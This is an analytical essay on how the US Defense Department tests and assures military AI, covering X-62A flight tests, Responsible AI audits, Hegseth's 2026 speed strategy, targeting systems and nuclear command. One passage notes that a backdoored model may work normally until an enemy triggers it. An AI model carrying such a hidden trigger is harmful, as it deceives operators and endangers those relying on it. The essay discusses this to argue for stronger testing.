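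Josh Wallin, a researcher at CNAS, told Air & Space Forces Magazine's audience that many of the novel maneuvers that had excited the developers in simulation led test pilots to switch the software off and end the test. The program's own accounts are milder. Its manager at DARPA reported "some differences" from the simulations but no major issues, and *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (Defense News, 2024) reports that the pilots aboard never had to take over flying. These accounts may be compatible, since a pilot can stop a test because a maneuver looks wrong without having to rescue the aircraft, but none gives the number of tests that pilots stopped.

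The X-62A made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, says the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software during that time. The flights were a good way to find and fix problems, but they could not prove the final version reliable. Even 21 flights of one unchanged program without a failure would have shown only that it fails on fewer than about 13 percent of flights.

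According to The Air Current, the aircraft's older safety system monitors more than 200 limits to keep the aircraft within safe bounds, much as a runtime monitor would. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said this allowed the team to update the software and fly it again within hours. An operator would need much stronger evidence about the software itself to trust a front-line drone that had neither such a system nor a pilot watching over it.

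DARPA also looked for signs of whether pilots trusted the software to fight while they attended to the wider battle. Researchers fitted sensors to the cockpits of training jets to record the pilots' physical responses. A pilot may be calm even when the software is flying badly, so these readings are useful only alongside a record of how well it was flying at the time.

According to CNAS (2025), Wallin's March 2025 report, *Safe and Effective*, recommends that operators work with developers from early on, so that a pilot's objections come up before the first flight. It also recommends shared simulators that have been checked against reality, and contracts that require companies to tell the government more about how they designed a system. Wallin told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the department should test personnel software very differently from a weapon.

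In CNAS's later report *Lessons in Learning* (2025), Wallin imagines two attack drones from different manufacturers approaching the same vehicle. One classifies it as an enemy tank and the other as a friendly personnel carrier, both with high confidence, and jamming prevents any human from resolving the disagreement. If each drone distinguishes friend from enemy correctly 95 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 9.5 percent of vehicles. Testing each drone separately would give both the same good score but would not show what they would do when they disagreed.

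## Did the Pentagon take this advice, and is testing enough?

Sheppard thought the Defense Department should pay for tests like the one Wallin's two drones would need. Two of the four recommendations in Sheppard's CFR brief bear on assurance. One was to fund the security and testing research that companies neglect, along with specialized AI chips. The other was that every organization with a stake in military AI should show a return on its spending, which would require the department to choose measures of success and routinely collect the data.

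Measuring returns is a limited safeguard because a tool that saves thousands of hours but makes a few terrible mistakes can still show a good return. Whether the measurement reflects those mistakes depends largely on what the department counts.

### What the department did

The department has written a lot of guidance, including the 2025 guidebook on testing. In 2022 it also adopted a plan with 64 lines of effort for "Responsible AI," its name for making AI safe and trustworthy enough for people to adopt quickly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the results in October 2026. In *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, Oliverio (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts were incomplete that April. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts, and its working council had not met from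 late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other work, such as guidance on generative AI, had taken priority.

According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the department counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026. The plan left most of the checking to the armed services and defense agencies. The three people were not expected to check every use, and could not have done so.

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, once part of Sheppard's Pentagon portfolio, was cut more sharply. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff roughly in half in May 2025 and allowed seven days to do it. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. The services can still test those programs, but nobody independent of the buyer oversees the testing. Kane and Chaudhry conclude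 that the Pentagon has nobody who can independently evaluate generative AI on the scale it needs. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, but the auditors' staffing figures are consistent with that conclusion.

In January 2026 Hegseth made speed the priority. In his strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), as the department now also calls itself, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The memo lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding. It creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and directs the department's AI office to arrange for new commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release.

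The board cannot waive tests that Congress requires by law. But the department's ethical principles for AI and its directive on autonomous weapons are internal policy, so under the memo's wording the board could waive requirements based on them.

Hegseth ordered measurements, as Sheppard had advised. The AI office must track how much people use each system and its effect on their missions, and future funding will depend largely on these figures. For the seven leading projects, the office must also track speed of deployment. Mission impact could include errors if officials choose to count them, but figures on usage and speed would not show them.

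Sheppard's former think tank, CSIS, proposed a better measure in December 2025. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, by Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan, calls for "uplift studies," in which people do the same task with and without AI. Suppose one group of planners spends four hours on a set of targets and makes six errors, while a group with an AI tool spends one hour and makes nine. Usage figures would show that the second group used the tool, and speed figures would show that it worked four times as fast. An uplift study would also show that it made three more errors.

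Jensen and Atalan think evaluation is still the weak point because so few benchmarks (sets of test problems with a scoring method) deal with military work. They searched a public archive of research papers and found that studies of language model benchmarks rose from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025. Only about 2 percent concerned defense, and most of those covered cyberattacks or biosecurity. The search would have missed classified tests, and they were launching a project to build military benchmarks. Their stronger point is that the department's published test guidelines don't include a working collection of benchmarks for military tasks, so testers who follow them still have to devise the tests.

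In June 2026, President Trump adopted a policy close to what Sheppard had asked for six years earlier. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) makes assurance one of four pillars of policy and directs agencies to prioritize research on reliable and robust AI. It also calls for standard testing methods by October 3 and for a test range if Congress funds it.

Kane and Chaudhry object that Trump put no office in charge of assurance and directed no funding to it. He did assign the job of devising testing methods to the defense secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and to the director of national intelligence, but that is a smaller job than running the tests. Congress had separately authorized a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee, and Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed the deadlines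 for all three. It also missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, even though rules had been waived for them.

### The dispute over speed

Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, wrote *Building Trust through Testing* (2020) with Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz. Much like Sheppard, they argued that the department had to adapt its testing to machine learning before it could adopt the technology widely. The best reason for this view is that soldiers do not use equipment they distrust. Kane and Chaudhry apply this reasoning to the 30-day rule, arguing that if nobody has worked out how a model fails, operators will learn to distrust it and work around it.

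Hegseth's best reply is that waiting is also dangerous, because a force that waits for perfect evidence may have to fight with worse tools than its enemy. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him calling testing and other barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences." Kane and Chaudhry concede part of this, noting that a single approval to run software on a government network can take 12 to 18 months, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model several times.

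Suppose a staff handles 1,000 cases a month by hand and gets 100 wrong. A new tool would probably get only 50 wrong, but it has a one-in-five chance of suiting local conditions badly and getting 400 wrong. A test would show which of these is true, and a month of real use might too, if somebody checks the results. The staff would work by hand during a test, and would go back to working by hand if the tool proved bad.

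| Policy | Expected errors in the first year |
|---|---|
| Never use the tool | 1,200 |
| Use it at once, and nobody notices if it is bad | 1,440 |
| Use it at once, and drop it after a month if it is bad | 780 |
| Test for one month, then decide | 760 |
| Test for six months, then decide | 960 |

In the table, six months of testing does more harm than immediate fielding if users soon notice a bad tool, but immediate fielding is the worst choice if they never notice. Software that predicts engine failures is close to the first case, and targeting software is often closer to the second. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody, inside or outside the program, can say how many of Maven's identifications in the war with Iran were correct. Hegseth's strategy relies on rapid feedback from the field, so it is weakest where that feedback is unclear. Every error also has equal weight in the table, which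 makes fielding an untested targeting tool look safer than it is.

Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, call the choice between speed and responsible use a "false dichotomy." Their example is a program to modernize command centers, in which operators worked directly with engineers. The program produced a first usable version in 18 months, which went into use around the world six months later. Plumb used to head the office that ran the program, and the two describe its AI tools as validated but give no test results. The case shows that the department can move quickly with its safeguards in place, but it doesn't show how many problems those safeguards caught.

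*Governance as a “Blocker”*, a 2026 legal commentary, objects to the strategy on other grounds. It argues that the waiver board turns oversight from a baseline into a negotiable exception. Kane and Chaudhry sensibly suggest that officials grant quick, provisional security approval and keep monitoring the software, but never waive an independent team's check of whether each model does its job.

### Whose trust counts?

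Morgan Plummer, a former Army officer and defense official now at an advocacy group, thinks the argument starts with the wrong people and would let operators' definition of trustworthy AI prevail. In *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, Plummer (2025) expects engineers to define it as secure and verified in a laboratory, and lawyers to ask for explanations and a human who can take the blame. Operators want AI that is reliable, easy to use and able to keep working in battle.

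His best argument against relying on technical assurance is that the department may never achieve it, and would be left with huge investments in systems it can't fully field. Statistics give him some support, because however many trials a system passes without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate never reaches zero, and a nervous official can always ask for more tests. He also recalls radios that passed every laboratory test and then overheated in the field.

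Officials can avoid endless testing by deciding in advance how much evidence each use requires. The radios needed better validation because laboratory tests had not reproduced the conditions that mattered. Operators also cannot see every fault. For example, a model with a planted backdoor may work perfectly for months until an enemy triggers it.

Kane and Chaudhry give an example of operators trusting a machine too much. In 2003, Patriot air defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran in a largely automatic mode that had conditioned their crews to trust them. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that when the system's assumptions failed, the crews had no way to question the sensor data. The example is also a problem for advocates of testing, because the Patriot had been tested for decades.

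Plummer would ask whether a system works with poor communications, reduces the operator's mental load, connects to other software without requiring an engineering degree, and fails gracefully. Testers could investigate all of these by experiment, and he does not want to rely on a show of hands instead. He also wants Congress to require an operator trust assessment, alongside cybersecurity and operational testing, before a system enters production.

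The remaining disagreement with Sheppard is narrower than his title implies. It is about whether test results or operators' opinions should prevail when they conflict. The safest rule would let either failed tests or operators' objections stop a system. Operators often know about problems that testers missed, so they should be able to refuse a system that passed its tests. Their enthusiasm for an untested system is much weaker evidence that it works, for the reason the Patriot crews discovered.

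### Is a tested system a responsible one?

Owen Daniels of Georgetown's CSET told Oliverio that "Responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI." The department's own principles, which it adopted in February 2020 on the advice of a board of technology leaders, ask for more than that:

- *Responsible:* people use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for what the AI does.
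- *Equitable:* the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- *Traceable:* staff understand the technology and can audit its data, design and methods.
- *Reliable:* each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within them throughout its life.
- *Governable:* people can detect unintended consequences and shut down a system that misbehaves.

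Only the reliability principle explicitly calls for testing. Tests can also show whether an off switch works or whether errors fall mainly on one group of people, but they can't determine who is responsible for a mistake or how many mistakes are acceptable.

Israel's Lavender system, which flagged suspected militants in Gaza, shows why testing is not enough. Kane and Chaudhry cite an investigation by +972 Magazine, parts of which the Israeli military disputes. It reported that Lavender flagged some 37,000 people, that officers put its error rate at 10 percent, and that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The system stayed in use with this estimate in hand, and a more precise one would not have made the decision to use it more defensible.

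Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, told the Associated Press she worried that the 2020 principles were "ethics-washing" and said the word "appropriate" was open to many interpretations. Jensen and Atalan consider the principles sound but largely theoretical until someone turns them into benchmarks. Better tests would address Jensen and Atalan's complaint but not Suchman's, because no benchmark can test for appropriate judgment until someone defines it.

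Hegseth's January strategy uses "Responsible AI" differently. Under that heading he rejects models with "ideological 'tuning'" and models whose makers restrict lawful military uses. He does not mention reliability or testing there.

In *Just Preparation for War and AI-Enabled Weapons* (2023), Mitt Regan and Jovana Davidovic argue that states have a moral duty to test these weapons. They extend the just war tradition, which asks when and how a state may fight, to how a state prepares for war. Because AI-enabled weapons carry a particular risk of unlawful harm, a state that means to fight justly must rigorously test their safety and reliability and review whether they can comply with international law before deploying them. On this view, deploying an untested weapon is wrong even if it works, because the state had no right to take the risk.

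They add a second duty, to develop such weapons without frightening rivals into fielding their own with too little testing. A state could test every weapon thoroughly and still fail in this duty. Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins," and that message might lead a rival to cut its testing short. His defenders could answer that rivals are already racing, and that the United States would fall behind if it alone held back. That would be a reason to seek agreements on testing, but it doesn't show that an untested weapon is safe to use.

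### A directive about weapons

Sheppard pointed out that Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and often cited as the Pentagon's rule on AI, covers autonomy in weapons, meaning the human role in selecting and attacking targets. A weapon can be autonomous without AI, as when an older missile follows fixed rules to home in on radar signals. Most military AI is not in weapons, so the directive doesn't cover it.

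Kathleen Hicks, whom Sheppard had followed to the Pentagon, approved the Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to Lawfare, it refers to AI directly and clearly separates it from autonomy, which the 2012 version did not. It bans no type of weapon, but sets out which ones need an extra review by senior officials. Breaking Defense reports that the revision added ethical principles, a flowchart for reviewers and a working group, but no major new limits. The revision cleared up some of the confusion over terms that Sheppard complained about, but her main point still applies because the directive covers only weapons.

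That limit matters more now that software helps choose targets for humans to approve. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the chain of software leading to a strike should itself count as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

In June 2026 Trump gave the department 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned Hegseth in a letter that a rushed revision could weaken safeguards. He listed requirements that weapons work as intended, stay within a set area, resist enemy manipulation and allow people to stop them. He also asked how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations. Covering those recommendations would extend the directive beyond the weapons themselves. It is unclear from the public record whether Hegseth has issued the new version.

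### The unease of technology firms

Sheppard wrote that the lack of clear policy had made activists, foreign governments and parts of the technology industry uneasy about companies that work with the department. She was unsure that the new principles would reassure them, and she was right to be cautious in at least one important case. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Anthropic insisted on limits to using its Claude model for fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance, and the department declared the company a supply chain risk. Hegseth's strategy had already called for AI contracts to permit "any lawful use."

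The unease was not universal, since on May 1, 2026, the department increased the number of authorized suppliers of leading AI models on its most secret networks from one to eight. Better testing could narrow some disputes of this kind, such as those over whether a model is reliable enough to control a weapon. But it can't settle whether a government should use surveillance software, even if tests show that the software works.

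### Before a nuclear launch

Sheppard's December 2020 CSIS paper, *Left of Launch*, deals with AI that can influence the use of a weapon without being part of one. Its summary calls handing nuclear launch decisions to AI "a future we should avoid," then turns to uses far "left" of a launch, meaning earlier in the chain of events: security and defense, intelligence and warning, modeling and data analysis, and logistics and maintenance. Machine learning might help design the next ballistic missile, or spot an adversary's mobile launchers and direct satellites toward them, while a human still makes the final decision.

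False alarms from such software could affect that decision. Suppose a launcher detector scans 10,000 images a day, two of which show launchers on the move. It finds both and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest, so analysts get about 12 alerts and can check each one. Then snow falls, and the false alarm rate rises to 1 percent. Analysts now get about 100 alerts, which make it look as if the adversary is dispersing its missiles, as it might before a war. If the analysts lack time to check them all, a false warning could reach a president even though everyone followed procedure.

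Keeping a human in charge of the launch would not correct that warning. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, agrees that humans should keep control of launch decisions, but wants the department to use language models to study how a conflict might escalate. This use also comes well before a launch, and a poor model could make a dangerous move look safe.

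Officials may also struggle to identify which software has a nuclear role. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* counts more than 100 nuclear command systems in the Air Force alone, and notes that many ordinary networks and sensors feed into the nuclear enterprise or could do so. The summary of Sheppard's paper recommends managing the risks where keeping AI out is not feasible. To do that, officials would first have to trace which ordinary systems supply information to nuclear commanders, including some that their builders never thought of as nuclear.
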